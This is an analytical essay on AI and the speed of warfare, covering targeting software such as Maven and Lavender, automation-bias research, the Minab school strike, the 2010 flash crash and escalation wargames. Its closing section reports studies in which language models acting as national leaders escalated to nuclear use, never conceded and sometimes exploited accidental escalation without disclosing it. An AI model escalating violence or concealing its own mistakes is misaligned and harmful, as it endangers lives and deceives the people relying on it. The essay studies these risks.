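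Budish and colleagues blamed the design of the market, in which exchanges process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a nanosecond's lead is enough to be first. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, 100 milliseconds and then fill them together at a single price. Suppose one firm is a millisecond faster than its rivals. Under continuous trading, it wins every race. In a 100-millisecond batch, its speed helps only if the news arrives so late that the fast firm can still get its order in and the others can't, which happens about one time in a hundred. Otherwise the firms have to compete on price.

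Batching trades reduces the disadvantage of being slightly slower. Firms don't have to trust each other or give up their fast computers, but they all have to trade through the same exchange, and two armies have no equivalent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global risks, Scharre pointed out that markets have circuit breakers that stop trading when prices swing too violently, but nobody can pause a war in the same way. He finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how to put one into practice.

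The comparison with futures trading also overstates the importance of speed. When the futures price jumps, every trader knows what to do, and all that matters is who does it first. Missile defence is much the same. But a general has to work out what the enemy is doing before deciding whether to reinforce a city, which is Boyd's orienting step.

### Whether the slower side loses

The argument above rests on the assumption that being slower does serious harm. If that harm (*b*) is small, so is the pressure to match a rival's speed. Lacey, in Small Wars Journal, treats being slower as close to total defeat. A more cautious case for speed, in the US Army War College's online journal War Room (2026), is that people and machines working together may not outperform either alone, contrary to the usual assumption, and that putting a human decision-maker into a system that runs at machine speed may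 spoil the system.

Robert Work asked how America should respond if its competitors hand their decisions to machines and those decisions are bad but faster, a question Scharre repeated to 80,000 Hours. If fast, bad decisions lose battles, America can let its competitors make them. Scharre thinks that working out how to use a technology has usually mattered more in war than having it first, or even having the best version of it.

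The war on Iran is the closest thing to a recent test. American forces found and struck targets far faster and controlled the sky. But Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during the 39 days of fighting, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). In June the Iranian government was still in place and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that much of the world's oil has to go through.

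According to an analysis in Breaking Defense (2026), Iran, the slower side, could lose the exchange of destruction as long as the United States came to feel that winning it wasn't worth the trouble. Iran was fighting for its survival and could endure sudden devastation, while Americans had less at stake and grew tired of a continuing inconvenience.

Arquilla judges the air campaign a failure and blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo for many of the campaign's mistakes, including the bombing of a school on the first day. He places the war in a long line of failures. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, but lost the war. In 2001 the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after American aircraft switched to supporting Afghan fighters on the ground.

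This history supports his case against strategic bombing better than it supports a case against speed. If bombing campaigns failed just as regularly when people chose all the targets by hand, we can't learn much from the failure in Iran about what AI added. The failure does show that speed wasn't enough to make an unpromising strategy work, but not how a slow army would fare against a fast one in a fight over territory.

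Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a nearly opposite argument by a writer named Schmitt, who thinks the United States failed to build on the tempo and scale of its first strikes and so gave Iran time to recover and adapt. But the same article gives a reason to doubt that more speed would have been enough. Iran kept ships out of the strait by maintaining a credible threat, which took little military capacity. Destroying targets sooner doesn't help much if a few surviving missiles deter shipping companies as much as a few hundred would.

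Arquilla thinks AI can be effective in smaller fights. He points to Ukraine, where a single operator can guide several drones towards the battle and let AI take over for the final strike. He also cites a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, in which a small force that used AI to manage its reconnaissance soundly beat a much larger one, and a set of simulated dogfights in 2020 that an AI pilot won 5–0 against an elite human pilot. The wargame and the dogfights were exercises, and neither had an enemy trying to deceive the software in ways its designers hadn't thought of. Still, he and Lacey would probably agree that if two drone swarms meet and only one has to wait for a person to decide, the other will win.

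They disagree about how much such a victory is worth. The evidence here fits Lohn's division between fast tactics and slow strategy. The value of *b* varies within a war: a fighter pilot or a ship's crew may lose everything by being a few seconds late, while a government that takes two days to decide whether to widen a campaign may lose very little. A state could then delegate the first kind of decision and keep the second.

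Lacey's best reply is that tactical defeats add up. A government that loses every drone battle in the first week may have no forces left to use, however carefully it decides. Iran could absorb its losses partly because it sits beside a strait that it can threaten cheaply, an advantage most countries lack. Taiwan, for example, would have to stop an invasion fleet from landing, and the opening battles could decide whether it succeeds.

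Scharre told 80,000 Hours that what works on the battlefield will ultimately determine how militaries change, but that militaries never really know what works until they fight. Until then, each government has to guess how much being slower would hurt. Officers have reason to guess high, because underestimating the harm may lose a war, while overestimating it mostly loses money and some control. Even Arquilla, who thinks the pursuit of tempo served America badly in Iran, expects rivals to exploit any country that restrains its AI development when others don't.

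## How human control weakens as the pace rises

A government that fears being too slow can leave officers the power to approve each strike and use software to speed up the work that leads to the approval. The officers keep their formal authority, but the software has already settled much of the decision by the time it reaches them.

Militaries use the term "decision-support system" for software that finds, ranks or proposes options, such as targets, for a person to approve. Such a system can take over a decision piece by piece. It may at first only gather information, then filter it, rank what remains, propose an action, and finally act unless someone objects. One program can do several of these jobs, and an army can skip some.

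### What the officer loses at each step

A machine that only gathers information mostly helps. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI to its forces, has said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and describes analysts consulting printouts from terminals in different places. But an analyst who fetched a printout probably knew where it came from and how old it was. When the data is combined on a single map, a photograph from seven years ago can look as current as one from this morning unless the designers show the date. Users also can't see data from databases that nobody connected to the map.

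Software has to filter this much data. CSIS reports an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. But filtering means officers no longer see what the software rejected. Suppose there are 200 missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles in a desert, and the software flags 300 vehicles, of which 180 are launchers. An officer who carefully checks all 300 can remove the 120 mistakes, but won't find the 20 launchers that the software left out.

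An officer short of time sees only the top of a ranked list, even if the rest is available. The officer also loses some control over priorities. The software needs a rule for weighing the danger to civilians against the danger from the missile, so that it can decide whether a launcher beside a village ranks above or below one in open country. Commanders used to make that judgement case by case, but now someone makes it in advance, possibly an engineer who knows nothing about the village.

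When the software proposes a complete strike, with a target, an aircraft and a weapon, the officer checks the plan for problems instead of working out what to do. Approving the plan is less work than rejecting it, which takes a reason and perhaps an alternative. The officer may also never consider whether to strike at all.

Once the machine strikes unless an officer stops it, an officer who runs out of time lets the strike go ahead, whereas at earlier stages the delay would have prevented it. If examining a target takes two minutes and the machine waits 30 seconds, the officer can stop only obvious mistakes. In their automatic modes, Phalanx and Aegis already fire unless someone stops them.

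David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. The distinction is clear when a machine draws a map or fires a gun, but much less clear when it filters vehicles for an officer, because the filter only supports the officer but has already excluded 9,700 vehicles from the officer's review.

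### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports American special forces, describes one danger of letting software filter, rank and propose options. In the example, a commander's aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. The commander can only approve or reject that building, because the software has already dropped the other possible targets and other readings of the evidence.

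Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. Training officers to be sceptical might help with that, but it does little for a commander in the triage trap, who has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require that systems show competing explanations, alternative targets or their own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

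His main example comes from an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system watching hotel cameras lost a man who left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise. Nothing in the software had broken, but it ranked that camera's feed below others where it had more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst was able to find the man the system had missed because the other sensor gave a reason to look, the footage still existed and there was time to watch it.

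One exercise is thin evidence, and Talbert offers it only as an illustration. Human staffs have always filtered plans before commanders see them, but a general choosing between three plans in 1991 could ask a colonel what else the staff had considered, and a different staff would probably have rejected different plans. CSIS estimates that Maven's software has roughly 80,000 users. If they all rely on the same filter, they will all miss the same things, and an enemy who learns what it misses can hide from all of them. Talbert cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoys drew one side's strikes away from real weapons, and that side lost about half its force.

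Some of his remedies require little effort. The software could hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and the officer could write one sentence saying why this target qualifies now. He notes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will tend to approve. He accepts that such measures may be impractical in missile defence and would reserve them for deliberate strikes, which made up most of the American air campaign against Iran in 2026.

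### Maven in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, did most of the jobs described above. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target, and generated plans that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. According to CSIS, a yellow box appears around a possible target, and the user compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike in the same program. Neither account describes Maven launching a weapon without a person's order.

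Before Maven, the same work took eight or nine systems, and people moved each detection between them by hand. Each transfer was slow, but it gave another person a chance to ask what the object was. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but the comparison it quotes covers only output and staff numbers, with no error rates for either cell.

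American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. By 5 March the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and it reached about 13,000 after 38 days. The time available to approve each one depends on how many approval lines were working, where a line is a group of people who handle one target at a time. If they never paused, they would have had:

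| | First day (1,000 targets) | Average over 38 days (13,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 86 seconds | about 250 seconds |
| Twenty lines | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |

The number of lines is not public, so nobody outside the military can say which row is more accurate. The table also assumes that officers approved each target on the day it was struck. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and officers could have approved fixed targets, such as naval bases, weeks ahead. If approvals began 30 days before the war, even a single line working around the clock would have had 43 minutes for each of the first 1,000 targets. The figure of 1,000 targets in a day therefore doesn't prove that anyone approved them in a hurry.

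Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing in the public accounts of Maven contradicts him. But his statement would be true whether an officer studied a target for an hour or glanced at a yellow box. It also doesn't cover what the software had removed before the final decision.

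The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that a person who has to approve a thousand recommendations a day is rubber-stamping them. That must be true of one person, but if twenty reviewers split the work, each would handle 50, and the claim would be much harder to defend. The Pentagon could respond by publishing how many people reviewed targets and how often they rejected one. A rejection rate near zero would be worrying unless the software was almost never wrong.

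The US military may not have complete records of which strikes used AI. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, investigated an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars and The Independent later asked about this strike, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI. If that is still the case, the military can't compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, a comparison it would need before trusting the software further.

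### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that the American military's preliminary assessment found the United States at fault.

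The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website, and that satellite images show that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Central Command still used outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the strike coordinates, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

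According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had noticed the change and flagged the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. This closely resembles Talbert's triage trap, because the most important fact about the building never reached the commanders, but the cause was an old database and a missing connection rather than AI.

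Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, said that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the target was a military site. But by July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

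If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged a doubt in the Minab case and people overrode it, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. It is not established whether AI also put the school on the target list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued. Lawmakers said the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the report in April, but the Pentagon had still not released it when Cohen wrote in mid-July.

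The strike is better evidence about haste than about AI. The building was a fixed target, and comparing recent satellite photographs with old ones would have shown the wall. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more automation for this reason, with software checking every target against a public map and sending anything odd to a person. Such a check takes seconds and could have run on all thousand targets, but commanders would still have had to be willing to wait while a person looked into the odd ones.

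AI may have contributed indirectly by letting commanders attack more targets than their staff could verify. Senator Mark Kelly understood that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had also been cut from ten people to one, according to a release from his office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

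Slow targeting can fail in the same way. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used a poor method to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that it was the only target the agency nominated during the war. The officials involved had plenty of time to check it and still missed the mistake.

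Oliverio reported that the critics who spoke at the September 2026 hearing in Washington also told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions that AI has shaped. They were concerned about software that only makes recommendations as well as weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a notice for what appears to be the same hearing, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre, but nobody from the Pentagon or from a company that makes the software. The people who know how many targets officers reject therefore did not testify.

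### Twenty seconds in Gaza

That hearing's record includes the 2024 +972 Magazine article in which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the Lavender system. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war in Gaza, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. The reported 20 seconds per target came from one of these officers, who used the time mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but would miss nearly every man marked by mistake.

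The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That rule could exist even if officers under pressure spent only 20 seconds on each target, so the two accounts conflict mainly over what officers did in practice. In particular, they disagree about whether officers treated Lavender's output as a list of people to attack, and no independent inspection has settled that.

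An officer reported the 20 seconds as time actually spent, whereas the 86 seconds in the Iran table come from dividing a day by a thousand. The fighting also doesn't seem to have forced the reviews to be that short. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each, or a month's work for 75 officers. A large military intelligence service could probably have found 75 officers, or it could have attacked fewer people.

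### Experiments on automation bias

More time and more reviewers help only if people use them to look for mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Half of the students also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The aid was usually right, and students could catch its mistakes by checking the gauges, which were always accurate. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those with only the gauges. When it prompted them to do something the gauges contradicted, they did it about 65 percent of the time.

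In a later experiment by the same group, crews of two made these errors as often as people working alone. Warning participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to overlook what the aid had missed. In a separate experiment, holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions worked better. These results support Talbert's written rationale more than they support adding a second officer.

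Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore teach officers just enough about AI to make them trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and trained officers might behave differently.

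In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7 percent of cases bad advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

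In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI critically and had more than 12 minutes per case.

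These experiments only partly support the idea that speed destroys human control. They show quite consistently that people miss what the machine misses, even without much hurry. The evidence that hurry makes this more frequent is weaker, and both medical studies are small. An officer with 29 minutes per target might approve almost as many mistakes as one with 86 seconds if nothing on the screen gives reason for doubt.

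Military conditions could be worse than those in a clinic. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that current evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress, under time pressure and within a chain of command. It adds that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference. None of the experiments above included a superior officer, but a captain who doubts a recommendation may have to disagree with a colonel who wants the strike as well as with the software.

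### The USS Vincennes

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people under time pressure make terrible mistakes on their own. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

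The Vincennes's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, and the aircraft's transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship, and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew members to misread the data. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, only half a minute less than the average of 250 seconds that one approval line would have had for each target in Iran.

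The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so officers had to read it from smaller displays and call it out in a noisy room. Software that compared the crew's reports with the radar's own record could have shown Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. This is a strong argument for using machines to check people, but less so for letting machines fire on their own, because the crew had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as their procedures required for flights leaving Iran. An automatic system instructed to shoot at approaching enemies might have treated that label as sufficient.

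A nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, was also tracking the airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, had no more time than Rogers but wasn't fighting gunboats, and he judged that the plane was not a threat.

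## What happens when fast systems face each other

Iran Air Flight 655 was an airliner and could not fire back. If the Vincennes had mistakenly fired on an armed drone programmed to return fire, the drone would have done so within seconds, and the ship's automatic defences might have responded before Captain Rogers understood what had started the fighting. A flash war would begin roughly this way. No two armies are known to have fought one, but trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way in the American stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. The exchanges recorded it second by second.

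### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $50,000 that tracks the shares of 500 large American companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by early afternoon the buy orders waiting in this market had shrunk from $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official investigation, which found that the program set its pace at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

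A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 10,000. If volume rose to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared and the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

Something close to this happened in the flash crash, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the investigation by the trade publication FOW. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell constantly but rarely hold much, first built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and as volume rose the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts,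 buying from and reselling to each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. By then the waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million, and the E-mini had lost 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, according to a later version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, but no order could go through until the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices steadied immediately. After falling 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, the E-mini rose 6.4 percent over the next 23.

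The pause worked by interrupting the other programs' reactions long enough for buyers to return. It didn't stop the original seller, the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51, well into the recovery.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved during the fall much as they had on the three previous days. They concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. The fund's role is still disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders to sell immediately at whatever price was on offer, but a later study found that about half its orders were of this kind. The fund had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but that sale took five hours and people did part of the work.

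### Why a war is harder to pause

The five-second pause worked because every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop all traders at once. As Scharre pointed out, no authority can do the same to two armies.

Trading in individual shares that afternoon gives some idea of what happens when each participant pauses alone. Many firms' systems shut down automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were errors or signs of a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. With so many firms gone at once, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. An army that stops shooting alone has a different problem, because the enemy can keep firing without facing return fire. In both cases, a pause is much safer if everyone pauses together.

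Pauses have been an incomplete remedy even on stock exchanges, which can impose them. In June 2010 regulators approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The SEC, the American stock market regulator, later compared these halts with the price limits that replaced them and found that the limits had not reduced the number of clearly mistaken trades that had to be cancelled.

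The sinking of a ship can't be undone the way a trade can be canceled. After the 2010 flash crash, the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Nobody had died, though people who had sold at prices less far from those levels had to accept their losses.

Falling share prices also tend to correct themselves, because investors have a reason to buy a share worth $40 when it sells for $20. A government that loses ships has no similar reason to stop fighting, at least in the first hour, and may well send more.

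Weapons are slower than orders to buy and sell. Missiles need time to fly, and boats run out of them. Except in computer networks, a flash war would probably last seconds or minutes, so people would have slightly more chance of stopping it than of stopping a flash crash. But trading programs interact every working day, and their owners can adjust them after each surprise. Rival armies keep their software secret and may only find out how their systems interact during a crisis.

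### Forty seconds at sea

Suppose countries A and B both keep armed, uncrewed boats near a disputed island, about 6 km apart. Each country has authorized its boats in advance to shoot at anything that seems to be attacking them, and to return fire when another boat in their group is attacked. The times below are invented, but none requires exotic technology.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An unarmed drone from A swerves to avoid a bird and heads towards one of B's boats |
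| 3 s | The boat's software classifies the turn as an attack, and its gun shoots the drone down |
| 6 s | A's boats return fire with two missiles, which need 20 seconds to arrive |
| 8 s | B's boats detect the launch and fire four missiles |
| 10 s | Alarms sound in both command centres |
| 26 s | A's missiles hit |
| 28 s | B's missiles hit |
| 40 s | The officers on duty have read the alarms and can give an order |

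The officers learn of the fighting two seconds after the last launch. If nobody can call the missiles back, the officers have no time to decide. A radio link that let them abort a missile in flight would give A's officer 16 seconds and B's officer 18, but each needs 30 to understand the alarm.

By the time the officers can act, they also have different accounts of what happened. A's officer could honestly tell a president that B started it by shooting down an unarmed drone and then hitting A's boats, while B's officer could honestly say that A started it with a drone's attack run and then launched the first missiles. The drone's log would show the swerve, but somebody has to find that entry, and then B has to believe it. The exchange between the machines is over by this point, and the two governments have to decide what to do next based on a misunderstanding that the machines created.

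How far such an exchange grows depends on how many shots each shot provokes. Call this number *r*. One mistaken shot then leads to *r* replies, *r*² replies to those, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the exchange dies out after a total of

1 / (1 − *r*)

shots, on average. At *r* = 0.5, that is two. In the table *r* is 2, because one burst from a gun drew two missiles and two missiles drew four. If the shots kept doubling every three seconds until the officers stepped in at 40 seconds, the boats would have tried to fire more than 8,000 times, so in practice they would have run out of missiles long before.

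If each round took a day instead, an officer could stop the exchange after the first shot, even with *r* at 2. If *r* were 0.5, the exchange would probably die out at any speed. So *r* determines whether the fighting grows, while speed affects how large it gets before a person can intervene.

*r* depends partly on military orders. If B had let its boats shoot down incoming missiles but not attack the boats that launched them, the exchange would have ended with A's two missiles. But B might have lost a boat, so a commander would be tempted to let the boats attack as well.

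### Wargames with human players

Researchers have looked for these effects by having experienced people play through imaginary crises. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that the conflict grew because a player's deliberate act had effects the player didn't foresee.

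The players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, but an enemy may not be able to see a software setting the way it can see a warship sent towards its coast. A government that raises its systems' autonomy to look determined could therefore fail to impress the enemy while still removing its own officers from the next decision. It would also be doing this during a crisis, when a mistaken shot is most likely to draw a reply.

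RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. Software might not distinguish a ship that holds its fire for a minute to show restraint from one that is reloading, so *r* might stay high even after both governments wanted it to fall. RAND calls the work exploratory, though, and one game can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

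CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a later study, seems at first to have found the opposite. It reports games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They all advised the fictional Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, over a small ally of Green's. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups whose briefings differed in only one item. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

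The crisis had three rounds. In the first, players picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing four of Green's advisers. In the third, it hit Green's own airfields, ports, early-warning radars and satellites. The players didn't know that CSIS had scripted all of Purple's moves.

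The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in overall strategy, in which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. Both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis down and talk to the other side. CSIS argues that these results count against the idea that AI makes rivals more likely to escalate. It also argues that earlier warnings of flash wars relied on literature reviews and illustrative scenarios.

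But 29 people are too few to support a confident "no difference". If 40 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other would choose an aggressive option, a standard statistical test with about 15 players in each group would miss that difference more often than not.

CSIS found one significant difference between the groups in the third round, when players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose heavier conventional attacks, hoping to end the crisis, while the better-informed players chose limited strikes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* criticizes arguments about AI and instability for generally making strong negative assumptions about uncertainty. The CSIS result gives some support to both sides of that dispute, since uncertainty seemed to do little harm while the players were still signalling and more once the fighting had spread.

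The two wargames tested different things, so their results don't conflict. RAND's players commanded machines that acted at machine speed. CSIS tested what people believed about a rival's machines, and no machine in its game could fire in response to anything. The script fixed Purple's moves, so Green's choices couldn't provoke a faster or harsher response, and a flash war could not have occurred. CSIS's players also had time to discuss diplomacy. If that discussion kept them calm, the study gives a reason to worry about systems that act before people can discuss anything.

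CSIS also argues that flash wars are unlikely because wars are rare, so software trained on past crises should treat a rise in surveillance flights as routine. It adds that a person will almost certainly be involved in the larger decisions. This reasoning seems sound for software that forecasts wars, but it applies less to a boat's defences, which can fire after classifying a single approaching object as a threat, without predicting a war.

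### Wargames between language models

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models make the decisions in simulated crises. In early games among invented nations, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and 107 national security experts respond to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but newer ones have produced similar results in some games.

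Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which didn't have to match their action.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

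GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a fixed final turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight matches. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

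Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the model that had made the choice knew this was unintended. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the matches. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents instead of explaining them. Gemini, for example, decided to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. This resembles the example of the swerving drone, except that here the side that made the mistake decided not to correct it.

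Other researchers have found that models escalated much less when they set their own goals. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on Red's terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

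League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may contribute more to escalation than a model's disposition does. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training texts that contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson accept that a few runs of each game can't settle this. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a list, which may also matter. If League and Dawson are right about objectives, that is not very reassuring, because a military would normally give its software an objective.

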